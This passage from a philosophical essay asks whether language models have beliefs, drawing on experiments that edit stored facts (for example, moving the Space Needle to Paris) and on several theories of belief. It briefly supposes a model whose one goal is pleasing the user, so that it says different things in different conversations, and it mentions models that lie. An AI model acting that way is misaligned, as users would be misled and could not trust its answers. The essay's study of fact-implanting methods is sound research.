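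Because of this restriction, the edited fact partly resembles a subdoxastic state. But it can combine with many other facts when it is the first step in an inference, so it is much more flexible than the rat's aversion. Stich doesn't say how many kinds of inference a state must support to be a belief, and there may be no exact number.

The models that failed to use an edited fact as the second step of an inference often used ordinary facts that way, so most of the difficulty lies with the edited fact. If they were equally bad at using any fact as a second step, the failure would reveal little about edited facts, since people also find some kinds of inference harder than others.

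Cherniak's stricter standard for active beliefs suggests another test, which is to include in the prompt the fact that connects an edit to its consequence. The model is then in a position like Jones's after the reminder. When Dong and colleagues tried this with Llama 3, the model still got about two-thirds of the questions on logical generalization wrong. Some of those questions have disputable answers, and others may not activate the edited fact. Still, if a person failed this often with both facts in mind, we would doubt that they believed them.

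Cherniak's explanation of human lapses also doesn't transfer easily to language models. In his account, people miss connections because they have to search a large memory and can think about only a few items at once. An MLP layer doesn't need to search, because it compares its input with every key at the same time. A transformer's nearest equivalent to a compartment is a group of layers, since a fact can be available in early layers and missing from later ones. A model can get around this division by writing out its reasoning.

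Bendaña and Mandelbaum speculate that when two fragments with contradictory beliefs are active together, they merge and the contradiction disappears. Researchers have not found a comparable process that corrects a model's later layers after an edit to its early ones.

How a fact enters the weights also affects how well it meets Evans's test. The model that learned a false baking temperature from documents could use it for several purposes, much as a person can use a belief about poison, while models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly on the same kind of test. The comparison with Smith fits facts from ordinary training better, because models often use them in inference, though they also fail to in many cases.

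## What do philosophers say the stored associations are?

Philosophers have drawn several conclusions from the experiments on stored facts. The most modest is that a language model has tacit knowledge, which requires less than belief does.

### Tacit knowledge

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) defends this conclusion with Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A program has explicit knowledge if it answers a question by looking up the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, whatever produces them. Conformity is a weak requirement because the same outputs can fit several rules. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might fit both the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule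 that cats have slitted pupils. Quine made a similar objection to Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar, arguing that many sets of rules fit what people say.

Davies's answer was to look at what causes the outputs. A system has tacit knowledge if it meets three constraints:

1. Semantic description: its inputs and outputs represent something.
2. Causal systematicity: when several pairs of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism is responsible for all of them. Davies calls this mechanism a causal common factor.
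3. Syntactic structure: inputs with the shared meaning also share a physical property, which brings that mechanism into play.

Suppose a network answers "Paris" both to "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and to "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in". It might have memorized the two sentences separately, or both answers might depend on a common factor. An experimenter can find out by changing whatever produces one answer and checking whether the other answer changes too, as it would if they depended on a common factor.

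Davies thought neural networks would fail the third constraint, because their representation of a word varies with its context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so no single property engages the mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar. A language model gives similar inputs similar vectors, which could be enough to send them through the same processing.

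Budding's evidence that paraphrases of a fact go through the same processing comes from ROME. Its edits generalize to paraphrases, which suggests that the paraphrases depend on a common factor. The edits are also fairly specific, which suggests that unrelated facts do not depend on that factor. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Neither the generalization nor the specificity is perfect, superposition may blur the boundaries between factors, and a factor may extend over several layers. Budding also accepts that causal tracing may not reliably locate the factors.

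The argument does not address whether edits propagate to related facts, but this weakens it less than it might seem to. Causal systematicity is always relative to a pattern, and if the pattern consists of questions about the tower's city, a question about its country falls outside it. Evans also thought that tacit knowledge serves only one project, so an association could count as tacit knowledge even if it never helped to answer any other question.

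However, the pattern could include more than paraphrases. A question about "the mayor of the city where the Space Needle stands" also depends on which city the Space Needle is in, and edits often fail on such questions. Budding also mentions an edited model that described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the Eiffel Tower, as if the tower were in Berlin. If successes like this one support the claim, failures on questions like the one about the mayor should count against it.

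A more serious problem is that an edit can generalize even if the model's original answers had no common source. If a model had memorized a separate answer for each phrasing of a question, and every phrasing contained the word "Needle", an edit that strongly promotes "Paris" after that word would change all the answers at once. Because ROME's edits often override the original fact without removing it, their generalization is mainly evidence about the new association.

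Removing the original is a better test, and the erasures by Chen and colleagues gave mixed results. Their consistent facts behaved as if they had a common factor, while their inconsistent facts behaved as if the model had memorized each phrasing separately. A model may therefore have tacit knowledge of some facts and only a collection of answers about others. More precise erasures could change this conclusion in either direction.

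### Reading propositions in a model

Chalmers claims more broadly that causal tracing is already a way of reading propositions in a model. A proposition is roughly what a sentence says, and a propositional attitude is a relation to one, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. We can't tell a system's attitudes just from which concepts are active in it. If the concepts for "kill" and "humans" are active, the system could be representing either that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even if we know the whole proposition, it could be a goal, a belief or just a supposition.

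Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running list of a system's attitudes. The log for a chess program might include the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it.

Theories of what gives a state its content usually appeal to information, use or both. A state carries information about cats if it tends to occur when cats are present, and its use is what it causes. Causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. A middle-layer state counts as representing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris because it leads to the output "Paris". This criterion is too weak, because a state that made "Paris" more likely for some other reason could also meet it.

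Requiring information as well would help, but it would raise a question about edits. The model presumably links the Space Needle to Seattle because its training text included the tower's location. The model uses the edited link to Paris much as it would use an ordinary fact, but that link exists because an experimenter chose the word.

Chalmers lists other limits of causal tracing. It tests one fact at a time, which the experimenter must choose in advance, and so far it applies to beliefs but not to goals or probabilities. It is also fragile, as the failures with reversed questions and with "fromage" show. Chalmers takes this to mean that the method has not found a robust representation of the proposition, though the model might still have one.

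One objection is that Chalmers sets the standard too low. If even a thermostat has generalized attitudes, saying that a model has one about the Space Needle is not very informative. Chalmers replies that such attitudes are useful in explanations. Someone could in principle predict every output from the arithmetic alone, but the calculation would be too long for a person to follow and would not show why the system acted as it did. This is a good reason to talk about attitudes, but it does not require them to be separate states. Chalmers says that a system can have propositional attitudes without having a language of thought or being built around such attitudes.

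Evidence that an edit disturbs other facts would therefore not change Chalmers's verdict, but evidence that the model's answers are unstable could. Chalmers suggests that a model has a false belief if it keeps giving the same wrong answer, but may have no stable belief if its answer depends on the prompt. An edited model would be unstable if it answered "Paris" when asked directly but still relied on "Seattle" in the second step of an inference. The new fact would count as a clear belief only if it held across wordings and tasks.

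Content may also depend on a system's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid called "water" is not H₂O, and most philosophers now accept that the word has a different meaning there. If attitudes work the same way, the weights alone do not determine which tower a model's association is about. Chalmers suggests either including facts about the environment in the interpretation or accepting a narrower content, such as a description that the model associates with the name.

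### Can the same method interpret agents?

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, questions whether Chalmers's proposal works for AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps. Its argument comes from Quine and Davidson. Suppose a system's beliefs and desires are those given by the interpretation that makes best sense of it. Several incompatible interpretations might make equally good sense of the agent's behavior and internal organization, and a thought log would then partly reflect the interpreter's choices.

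Suppose an edited agent books a flight to Paris when a user asks to visit the Space Needle. It might believe that the tower is in Paris, or that the user means a replica there. Asking it more questions would rule out some interpretations, but perhaps never leave just one.

Chalmers has a partial reply. He follows David Lewis, who allowed interpreters to use all the physical facts about a person, rather than Davidson, who allowed them only behavior. An interpreter of a neural network can examine every weight and activation. If the agent had a feature for replicas, the feature's activity would help decide between the two interpretations. But the interpreter would first need to work out what the feature represents, which is the same kind of problem on a smaller scale.

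The abstract concludes that we must either give up this approach to attitudes or find strict constraints on interpretation. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, prefers constraints, because any behavior makes sense if we attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to the agent. We therefore need to compare the beliefs we attribute with those a rational agent would have in the same circumstances. Propagation matters more under this standard, because a rational agent that believed the Space Needle was in Paris would also believe it was in France. An interpreter then has less reason to attribute the first belief to a model that denies the second.

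### Representation and action

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have internal representations of the world. They leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires.

Their main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. The researchers also left games with a quarter of the possible openings out of its training, and the model did equally well on those games, which memorization would not explain.

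Goldstein and Levinstein also cite research that traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a prompt to an answer. It found that the model answers some questions by combining separately stored facts, and that the same core features represent a concept in English, French and Chinese. This makes it less likely that the result for "fromage" in GPT-2 holds for language models in general.

However, the representations Goldstein and Levinstein defend are activations, while the localization experiments are about facts stored in the weights. An argument by the philosopher Grace Helton creates a particular problem for calling those stored facts beliefs. Helton holds that people have a belief only if they ought to change it when they meet strong evidence against it, and that they ought to change it only if they can. A model's weights are fixed after training, so nothing a user says can change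 an association stored there.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to evidence within a conversation, where their activations change. They accept that Helton's argument might still leave models with occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones. Models would then believe some things, but the associations stored in their weights would guide action and inference without being beliefs. Editing a stored association does not show that it responds to evidence, because the experimenter makes the change.

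Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief in terms of action, in which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. AI agents that write software seem to fit this definition. They plan, run tests and change the plan when a test fails, and it is natural to explain this by what they believe about the code. But users set the agents' goals, each session usually starts without memory of the last, and the agents' behavior reflects a mixture of training and instructions with no clear order of priority.

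Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability is potentially the most serious threat. A small change in a prompt can produce very different behavior. They suggest two replies:

- Each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. But every conversation uses the same weights. If a model uses an association in one conversation and ignores it in another, the association would be a belief of one agent and not of the other.
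- A model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things in different conversations to achieve it. On this reply, what a model says is a poor guide to what it believes, which also weakens most of the evidence from editing, since the usual tests score what the model says.

An edit would strengthen the case for belief only if it changed what an agent does as well as how it answers. For example, after the edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, an agent planning a visit should search for flights to Paris, allow for the exchange rate and choose a hotel near the Seine. The closest existing tests are Slocum and colleagues' related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, on which training on documents did much better than AlphaEdit.

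### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that even an accurate representation of the world may not be a belief, because truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs but not for every representation. For example, someone who believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken if they aren't, but someone who only imagines it has made no mistake.

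While a model is learning to predict text, the purpose of its internal states is to help it predict well. It might build a detailed representation of the world for this purpose, but a simpler, false one would be better if it improved the predictions. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only this training generally do not have beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, because truth then becomes part of the states' purpose. Connecting a model to the world through a camera or training it on text that developers chose for being true might have the same effect.

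Many of the editing experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which were trained only to predict text. By this standard, none of these models' associations were beliefs, however cleanly ROME could separate them. An association in Llama-2-7b-chat, which was also trained on human feedback, might be a belief.

It's odd that this further training should matter so much, since developers give it to a model that has already learned most of its facts. If the association between the Space Needle and Seattle works exactly as it did before the training, it is hard to see what has turned it into a belief. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that what a state is for depends on its history, as many philosophers think is true of hearts and kidneys. But they admit they have not fully worked out what gives a state this purpose. One difficulty is that human raters reward what they think is true, and they may be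 wrong.

Goldstein and Levinstein object that training to predict a physics textbook favors a model that represents some physics, so ordinary training may already select partly for truth. Hofweber and colleagues answer that truth is then only a means to good prediction. But evolution presumably also favored true beliefs in humans only as a means to something else, and truth is still the standard for human beliefs.

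Hofweber and colleagues also explain failed propagation differently. An edit is not a rational change of mind, because it happens to the model from outside, but if the model has beliefs, they should still be consistent afterward. If it then puts the Space Needle in both Paris and the United States, it is irrational, as a person would be. Standards of rationality don't apply to a model without beliefs, just as they don't apply to a toaster. On this account, failed propagation can be a fault in a model that has beliefs, so we need other grounds for deciding whether a model has them.

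They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a statement $p$:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of all the ways the model could agree when asked "Is it the case that $p$?", and $ds(p)$ is the same total for disagreeing. If a model agrees with probability 0.3, disagrees with probability 0.1 and otherwise avoids the question, its degree of belief is $0.3/(0.3 + 0.1)$, or 0.75. This measure would test whether the model accepts the whole statement, whereas the usual editing scores compare "Paris" with "Seattle" as the next word. It would not work for a model that lies.

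An editing score alone could not change this verdict, because the view concerns what a state is for. A more relevant experiment would test whether rewarding truthful answers on some topics also weakens false associations on others. If rewarding them had this effect, we would have some reason to think truth had become a standard for the stored facts as well as for the answers the raters saw.

### An internal mark for truth

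Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses that mark to produce its output. The mark might be a single direction in the space of hidden states, shared by sentences as different as "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seven is larger than two". This differs from a stored factual association, which links one subject to one object, so an experimenter could find every association in a model without finding the mark.

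A representation is more like a belief the better it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the mark is usually right about settled facts that the model should have learned.
- Coherence: sentences with the same meaning get the same mark, a sentence and its negation get opposite ones, and the mark also works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same method can read the mark for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
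- Use: the model relies on the mark. If an experimenter makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

A probe's accuracy can be misleading on its own. Earlier researchers trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and reached high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. The probes must have learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is not enough either, because other sets of claims, such as what most Westerners believe, could also be fairly coherent.

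More recent results are encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested the same four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* and found high accuracy in large models. Shifting activations along the directions they identified reliably changed the models' behavior, and probes trained on varied data worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly good in attention heads, whereas most searches for stored facts have concentrated on MLP layers.

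One objection to the uniformity criterion is that it measures how easily we can interpret a model, not whether the model has beliefs. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would be hard to interpret but could still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein largely accept this. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and allow that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single representation of belief.

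Their approach suggests a simple test of an edit: check whether it changes what the model marks as true or false. If ROME only makes the word "Paris" likely, the model may still mark "The Space Needle is in Paris" as false. Slocum and colleagues ran tests of this kind and found that training on documents made models mark most of the false facts as true. Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to say how beliefs should change when the weights do, so they would not object that an edit is an unreasonable way to change a belief. But the resulting beliefs should be coherent, so an edit that changes the mark for the city but not for the country would still fall short.

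### Belief without stored items

Some philosophers do not require a belief to be an internal state. Davidson and Dennett defended interpretivism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they are the best explanation of sufficiently complex behavior. Dispositionalism, a closely related view, identifies a belief with a pattern of dispositions. In Eric Schwitzgebel's version, someone who believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle tends to say so, look for it on a map of Seattle, conclude that it is in Washington State and feel surprised to hear otherwise. A believer does not need every disposition in the pattern, as long as they fit it well enough.

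A language model may not feel surprise, but the rest of the pattern can apply to it without much change. Chalmers mentions that Schwitzgebel has proposed a modified notion, "belief*", that avoids questions about consciousness.

On both views, finding where a fact is stored reveals very little about what a model believes. Two models that would always answer and act in the same way would have the same beliefs, even if one had a separate entry for each fact and the other mixed all its facts together, as in Network A. It would not matter that causal tracing fails to predict where edits work, or that an edit to one fact slightly changes the weights behind thousands of others.

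A model's outputs and actions settle much more of the question. After a typical edit, a model gives the new city in response to most wordings, but it often fails to use it as the second step in an inference and may drop it when challenged. Schwitzgebel describes people with similarly mixed dispositions as "in-between believing". There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the edited model believes that the tower is in Paris, and a full description of when it acts as if the tower were there would leave out nothing about what it believes. For the answer to be a clear yes, an edit would have to produce most of the dispositions that go with the belief, including inferring its consequences and acting accordingly. The edit could also change unrelated facts, though widespread damage would make the model's behavior harder to interpret.

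Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum reply that a theory of belief should explain dispositions. They hold that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, and that psychology can discover what this relation is by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs. The warehouse fire experiment shows why this approach is attractive. A dispositionalist can describe how readers remembered the correction and still mentioned the paint, but a theory that the correction and the earlier claim are stored separately can also explain this and suggest when each will come to mind.

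Research on editing supports their point about explanation. Tests of answers alone can show which inferences a model fails to make from an edited fact, but Shi's study of the hidden states led to a method for making new facts more usable.

A dispositionalist can accept all of this. Sugar's chemistry explains why it dissolves, but being soluble is not the same as having a certain chemistry. Likewise, what a model stores could explain why it has a belief without being the belief. The two sides disagree most clearly about systems that behave alike for different reasons, such as the model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to accept facts from its prompt. While the fact is in the prompt, a dispositionalist would say that this model has nearly the same belief as one that learned the fact from documents, apart from how easily it gives the belief up. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would ask whether either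 model had stored a representation with the right structure.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would also hold an edit to a stricter standard than a dispositionalist would. Changing one stored item should change the answers in both directions, from the tower to the city and from the city to the tower, and the item's parts should also appear in other facts. ROME's edits fail the first requirement, and the reversal curse suggests that many facts from ordinary training do too. If a model gave all the right answers only because it stored each direction separately, a dispositionalist would count that as one belief, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would have reason to doubt that it was.
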